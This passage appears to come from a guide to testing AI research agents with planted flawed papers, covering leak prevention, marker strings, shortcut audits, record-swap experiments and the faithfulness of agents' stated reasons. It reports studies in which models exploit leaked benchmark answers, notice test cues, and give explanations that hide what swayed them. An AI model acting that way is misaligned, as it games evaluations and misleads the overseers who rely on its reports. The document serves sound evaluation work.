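A planted paper is written to be believed, so it could mislead people if it leaked. The bixonimania preprints were public, and a journal article cited one of them. The safest subjects are ones where a leak would do little damage. Someone who believed the lettuce paper would waste some salt and time. The sound papers need the same restriction because they describe methods that work. Neither group should deal with pathogens, toxins or medical treatment. Evaluators who alter a real paper should also remove its authors' names, so that a leaked copy doesn't attribute false results to them.

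The files belong in encrypted storage that few people can open, on a system with no route to the public web. Zhu and colleagues put their misleading documents only in isolated search pools during the experiments. Shah and Ozgur added each false article to the index for a single run and removed it before the next, which also stopped one planted paper from affecting a later question. In a matched test, researchers should add and remove the controls at the same time as the planted papers. Otherwise, the flawed papers would be the newest files in the index.

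To help trace leaks, evaluators put a marker string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every document of the corpus. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Evaluators can also check whether a later model can complete the string, which would suggest that the model was trained on the corpus. Failure to complete it proves little, because a model may have been trained on the string without memorising it, or someone may have removed the string before the text spread.

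If only the planted papers carry the string, an agent can pick them out immediately, and if all the papers carry it, the agent may still realise that it is in a test. One solution is to keep the string in the stored files, have the index remove it from what the agent sees, and add it back to any saved transcript that quotes the papers.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to believe any statement inside a special tag. They also put true statements in the tag so that the model would not learn to treat it as a sign of falsehood, and they discarded any training document containing words that would reveal the collection as artificial. Their work concerns training, not search, but an agent reading a test corpus would likewise treat a visible label as a sign of falsehood.

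The list of flawed papers should stay on a separate machine until the run is over, and folder names, file dates and file order should not reveal which papers are on it. An agent that finds the answers usually uses them, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They tested an agent with live web access on public medical questions. In one set, MedMCQA, it retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It was right about 98% of the time when it had found both the benchmark's web pages and an answer, compared with 84% when it had found only the pages. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, private questions and search records that auditors can inspect.

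Secrecy makes a test harder for outsiders to check. Shah and Ozgur withheld part of their corpus because others could use the system behind it to mass-produce misinformation, while Zhu and colleagues released their documents as a public dataset. Evaluators who invent a literature can publish an old corpus on a harmless subject, with its labels and marker strings, so that others can look for shortcuts. They can then generate a new corpus from a secret seed for the next test.

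## How can one tell whether shortcuts remain and whether the agent used them?

Careful matching makes shortcuts less likely, but evaluators still have to check whether anything besides the science separates the planted papers from the controls, and whether the agent used it. If an agent ignores an obvious shortcut, its score is still valid despite the flaw in the corpus. An agent can also distrust papers from obscure journals in a corpus where the journal is unrelated to whether a paper was planted, and then its score understates its scientific judgement.

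### Classifiers that get only part of each item

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that gets only part of each item in a dataset, usually a part that shouldn't be enough to work out the answer. If the classifier does well anyway, the dataset contains a shortcut.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* to examine SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a simple word-based classifier on the second sentences alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, although without the first sentence it shouldn't have done much better than the 34.3% scored by always choosing the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it scored 52% to 54%, compared with about 35% for the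 most common answer.

The clues came from how people wrote the sentences. Paid workers saw a photo caption and wrote sentences about it, including one that contradicted it and one that followed from it. To contradict the caption, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "no". To write a sentence that followed from it, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". People and models also write planted papers to order, so similar habits are likely.

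Three strong models that received both sentences scored 85% to 87% overall. They scored 92% to 93% on the pairs the classifier got right and 69% to 73% on the rest. This gap suggests the models also used the clues, though some of the remaining pairs may be harder.

Newer datasets have the same problem. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 datasets using six simple text features, including length, negations and hedging words. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, these features separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. On HaluEval QA they reached an AUROC of 0.973, largely because false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. MedHallu is the closest of the 14 to a planted-paper corpus, since it pairs reference answers to biomedical questions with false answers written by a model. There the six features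 reached an AUROC of 0.821, and length alone reached 0.710.

### Auditing a corpus of papers

Evaluators can check a test corpus by training three separate classifiers to tell planted papers from controls: one on metadata such as journal, date and citation count, one on format features such as file type and number of figures, and one on word frequencies. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the basic procedure of shuffling the items, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the rest. If the two groups don't differ in the features, accuracy stays near chance. In a small corpus, evaluators can divide the papers into five parts and test on each part after training on the other four.

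Namjoo and colleagues kept both answers to a question in the same part of the data. This precaution also matters when evaluators have written a sound and a flawed version of each study. If a classifier trains on the sound version of a lettuce study and is tested on the flawed one, it tends to label the flawed version as sound, because it has learned to associate that study's vocabulary with sound science. Accuracy can then fall below 50% and hide a real shortcut.

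Evaluators should report accuracy for each source of papers as well as overall. The simple classifier in the DAGPap22 contest, for instance, had a good overall score even though it mislabelled about 43% of the genuine excerpts.

A high score from the word-frequency classifier may come from words that describe the science rather than from surface cues. If only planted papers mention three-year-old seed, that phrase predicts which papers are planted, but it is part of the defect. To check, evaluators can withhold the methods and results from the classifier and read the words it weights most heavily. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) used a language model to sort 5,000 three-word phrases from employment tribunal cases by whether they gave away the outcome. Reviewers agreed on only 73% of these classifications, so the boundary between a giveaway and legitimate content isn't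 always clear.

These classifiers learn from labelled papers, but an agent has no labels. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* why it is worth testing for shortcuts both with and without training. They gave a language model questions about images and videos but withheld the pictures. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, the model scored 24.7 without training and 42.7 after training on other questions from the same test. The questions were generated from templates, and more than half of the counting questions had the answer 2. On MMMU, which requires a lot of factual knowledge, training did not improve the score. But a stronger model, GPT-4o, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures or any training on the test.

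A corpus of papers can have either problem. An agent without labels would struggle to learn that planted papers always cite exactly 30 works, but its training already lets it recognise machine-written prose. Evaluators should therefore also give a capable language model each paper's metadata or introduction, without any examples, and ask whether the paper looks fabricated.

### How far from 50% is too far?

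Suppose the corpus has 100 planted papers and 100 controls. A classifier that has learned nothing useful is right about each paper with probability 1/2, so its accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.035.

Two standard errors are about 7 percentage points, so a corpus without shortcuts will usually give an accuracy between 43% and 57%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives the same formula and points out that such tests are poorly suited to small datasets. The number under the square root includes only the papers used for testing, so if evaluators train on half of the corpus and test on the other half, the margin grows to 10 points.

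The threshold is slightly lower if evaluators test only for accuracy above 50%. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a study of brain recordings, reports that, with 200 items, accuracy must exceed 56% to be significant at the 5% level and 61% at the 0.1% level.

Results for a single source are much less certain. With 20 papers, the margin of error is about 22 points, so an accuracy of 70% could be luck. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites work in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on small datasets whose labels carried no information. Running several classifiers also makes a false alarm more likely. If three independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

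The formula is only approximate when evaluators test on each part of the corpus in turn, because the classifiers share most of their training papers. It is more reliable to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure many times, counting how often the shuffled labels give a result as good as the real ones. Namjoo and colleagues did this 10,000 times for their main audits, swapping labels only within pairs.

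A corpus can pass the audit and still contain shortcuts. With 200 papers, an observed accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 57%. In a balanced corpus, that would put a classifier's hit rate 14 points above its false-alarm rate, since the difference between the two equals twice the accuracy minus 1. Reducing the margin on accuracy to 2 points takes 2,500 papers. Evaluators who generate their own literature could produce that many for the audit alone, without asking specialists to check them. They would still need to audit the actual corpus, since a particular set of 200 papers can have quirks that the generation process doesn't usually produce.

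If the audit finds a shortcut, evaluators can delete the papers that reveal it most strongly. Namjoo and colleagues removed pairs from TruthfulQA until their classifier's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. Few planted-paper tests have enough papers to lose 40% of them. Gururangan and colleagues also warn that deletion can create new clues. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two categories. They suggest balancing clues across the categories instead, which for planted papers means correcting the production process and making new papers. Evaluators should then audit the corpus with features they didn't use for the repair, because the repair was designed to lower the score on the old ones.

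### What a clean audit can miss

A clue may appear only when two parts of a paper are read together. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built an extreme example in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They added a code word to each sentence of every SNLI pair, so that only the two words together gave away the answer. A classifier given one sentence couldn't use the code, while a model given both could answer perfectly from the code words alone.

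The original data had a milder version of the problem. A classifier given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the items that had seemed hard. In one item, the added noun was "camera", and the classifier could guess that a boy wasn't crying because people smile at cameras, though the word wouldn't help a person decide.

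In a planted paper, the date in the search record might contradict the date in the text. Neither the metadata classifier nor the word-frequency classifier could detect this, but an agent that opens the paper could. Evaluators can look for such mismatches with a classifier that is given the record, the format and the full text except for the methods and results.

An audit can also miss shortcuts because its classifier is too weak. Feng and colleagues mention SWAG, a multiple-choice test whose makers chose incorrect options that fooled a set of simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model, then solved it easily. So at least one of the audit's classifiers should use a model as capable as the agent under test.

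An agent does not necessarily use every shortcut the audit finds. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained a language model on SNLI, with all its clues, then rewrote the first sentence of items that a simple classifier could solve so that the correct answer changed. In one item, the second sentence was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," and the rewrite of the first sentence moved the girl from a green field to the Sahara.

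A model that relied only on clues in the second sentence would have kept its old answer. The trained model gave the new answer 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change. In the sixth, the second sentence had originally neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, but now followed from it, and the model gave the new answer only 42% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines can warn that a model might be ignoring the rest of the item but can't show that it is. Evaluators have to experiment on the agent itself to find out.

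### Swapping the records

The most direct experiment is a cue swap. Evaluators pair each planted paper with a control on a similar subject, swap their authors, journals, dates and citation counts, and run the agent again. Each paper keeps its methods and results, so an agent that judges only the science should reach the same verdicts.

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the titles, abstracts and records of ten computer-science papers and asked them to choose the best one for a query. When the researchers swapped records between prestigious and obscure papers, 39.2% of recommendations changed. The rate was 22% to 27% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 63% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

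Only 40.9% of these changes went towards a paper with a more prestigious record. Some recommendations would probably have changed anyway, because the researchers ran each prompt once, at default settings that include some randomness. A second experiment gives clearer evidence of a preference for prestige. When the researchers inflated the record of a middling paper, fewer recommendations changed (21.7%), but 68.2% of the changes went towards higher prestige.

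*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's clinical decisions change when its input stays the same. The agent was run ten times on each of 16 invented cases, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An agent that has to decide whether a paper is "reliable", without a definition, may be just as inconsistent.

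It isn't enough to subtract the rerun rate from the swap rate. Suppose an agent rejects a paper with probability p when its record is strong and q when it is weak. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected share of changed verdicts is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

The term with the ½ is the average rate at which verdicts change between identical reruns. The record's effect, q − p, adds only its square. If p is 50% and q is 60%, half of all verdicts should change after a swap. Of those 50 percentage points, 49 come from ordinary inconsistency and only one comes from the record, even though its effect is ten points.

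The direction of the changes is far more informative. In this example, the agent accepts a paper with the strong record and rejects it with the weak one 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6). It does the reverse 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), so the difference is the full ten points. With 200 papers, about 60 verdicts would change one way and 40 the other, which is just enough to distinguish the result from an even split. Opposite effects can still cancel out, for example if an agent distrusts unknown journals in one subfield and famous ones in another.

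A swap can also introduce inconsistencies. If a 2024 paper receives a record from 2019, it will seem to cite work published after it. Evaluators can estimate the effect of these inconsistencies by also swapping records between papers of equal prestige, since any systematic reaction to those swaps can't be due to prestige. Bellibatlu and colleagues include a similar control with an irrelevant attribute. Evaluators should also record which papers the agent opened in each run, because a swap may change what the agent chooses to read and not how it judges what it has read.

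### Hiding the records

Evaluators can also remove the metadata from every paper and run the agent again. If its hit rate drops, it was probably relying on the metadata. Howell and colleagues ran their AI reviewer with author identities hidden and then visible, and found that revealing them lowered the rate of recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate.

Telling an agent to ignore the records is no substitute for hiding them. The models Jinadu and colleagues tested changed 44.2% of their recommendations after a swap under a neutral prompt, and still changed 31.4% when a strongly worded instruction told them to disregard all prestige. A milder instruction raised the average rate for the three frontier models from 25% to 29%.

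An unchanged hit rate is harder to interpret. An agent that normally saves effort by checking journals might read the methods more carefully when it has no journals to check. It would then do equally well in both runs, even though it used the records when it had them. A swap avoids this problem because every paper still has a record.

### Two agents with the same hit rate

To see what these checks add, suppose the evaluators matched their papers badly, so that all 100 planted papers have weak records and all 100 controls have strong ones. They run two agents on the original corpus, run them again without changing anything, and then swap the records.

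| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted papers rejected, original records | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Controls rejected, original records | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Verdicts changed in an identical rerun | 16 of 200 | 16 of 200 |
| Planted papers rejected, swapped records | 59 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Controls rejected, swapped records | 21 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Verdicts changed after the swap | 18 of 200 | 88 of 200 |

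On the original corpus, both agents score 40 points, measured as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. After the swap, Agent A scores 38 and Agent B scores −40, which means Agent B now rejects sound papers more often than flawed ones. Averaged over the two corpora, Agent A scores 39 and Agent B scores 0. A crossed corpus would give roughly these averages in a single run, because it combines each kind of record equally often with sound and flawed science.

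The same runs show how strongly the records affected each agent. A change follows the record if the agent rejects a paper after the paper's record gets worse or accepts one after its record improves. Suppose that 10 of Agent A's 18 changes followed the record and 8 went against it. The effect is then (10 − 8) / 200, or 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about √18 / 200, or 2 points. If 84 of Agent B's 88 changes followed the record, the effect is (84 − 4) / 200, or 40 points.

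This calculation treats the verdicts as independent, but an agent that becomes suspicious halfway through a run may reject several papers together. Evaluators should therefore spread the papers over several runs and allow for differences between runs.

Subtracting false alarms from hits also means that an agent that rejects every paper scores 100 − 100 = 0, as does one that accepts every paper or rejects papers at random. Accuracy can be misleading when planted papers are rare. If five of 200 papers are planted, an agent that accepts them all still judges 97.5% correctly. Namjoo and colleagues prefer AUROC to accuracy for a similar reason. On two of their datasets, a classifier could reach high accuracy just by choosing the most common label. Evaluators could use AUROC here too if the agent rates its trust in each paper, for example from 0 to 100, instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

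### What the agent's reasons can prove

If an agent writes that the soaked seeds were fresh and the unsoaked ones three years old, it has evidently found the relevant passage. This is good evidence that it can detect the defect, provided it doesn't make the same criticism of control papers. But it may still have rejected the paper for another reason, such as an odd journal name.

An agent's failure to mention the journal is weak evidence that the journal had no influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints at an answer, some of them in metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged this in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so evaluators who read only an agent's final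 report would miss most of them. The measured rates also vary with the classification method, by up to 12.9 percentage points across three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses.

Instructions can make stated reasons even less informative. In Jinadu and colleagues' study, the strong instruction to ignore prestige reduced the share of explanations that mentioned it from 31.6% to 7.6%, while the share of recommendations that changed after a swap fell much less. The researchers treat this as a gap between what models say and what they do. But the instruction also told the models to base their explanations only on the research content, so at least part of the drop came from models following that instruction. An agent told to judge papers on their science may likewise give only scientific reasons, whatever influenced its verdict.

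Even so, stated reasons do carry information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had each of 18 models judge short cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain its answers. Five other models then predicted how that model would judge a slightly different case. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they saw the explanation, depending on which model wrote it. However, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicted the model's new answer wrongly.

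Evaluators can likewise treat an agent's reasons as predictions to test. If it blames the difference in seed age, they can give it the sound version of the paper, in which both batches are fresh. If it rejects that version too, seed age wasn't the whole reason. They can also ask the agent what edit would make it trust the paper, make that edit and see whether the verdict changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at suggesting edits that change their decisions. It also reports that one kind of prompt made the suggested edits look more like human reasoning but made them less faithful to the model's behaviour, so a plausible answer still needs testing.

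### What to publish

People will quote the hit rate, so evaluators should publish the false-alarm rate on matched controls next to it. They should give both rates for the original, swapped and hidden records, and report how many planted and control papers the agent opened. To repeat the test, other teams will also need the model version, prompt, sampling settings, number of runs and kind of web access.

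Evaluators should report the accuracy of each partial-input classifier, overall and by source, with the number of held-out papers and the margin of error. If they repaired the corpus after an audit, they should give the results from before and after the repair. If they count the agent's stated reasons, they should report how often it named the intended defect, how often it made the same complaint about control papers, and whether the grader read its reasoning or only its final report.

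Swap results need a baseline. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports influences about 5 to 14 times as large as the random drift measured by rerunning unchanged prompts. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) goes further by reporting the smallest effect that the audit could detect and equivalence margins, which define how small an effect must be to count as negligible.

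These margins matter most when a swap seems to have no effect. Suppose the evaluators decide in advance that an effect under 10 points is negligible. Agent A's effect was 1 point, give or take about 4, so they can say that records made no important difference to its verdicts. With only 20 papers and the same rate of changes, the margin would have been about 13 points. The effect would still not have been statistically significant, but the evaluators couldn't have ruled out an effect of 10 points or more.
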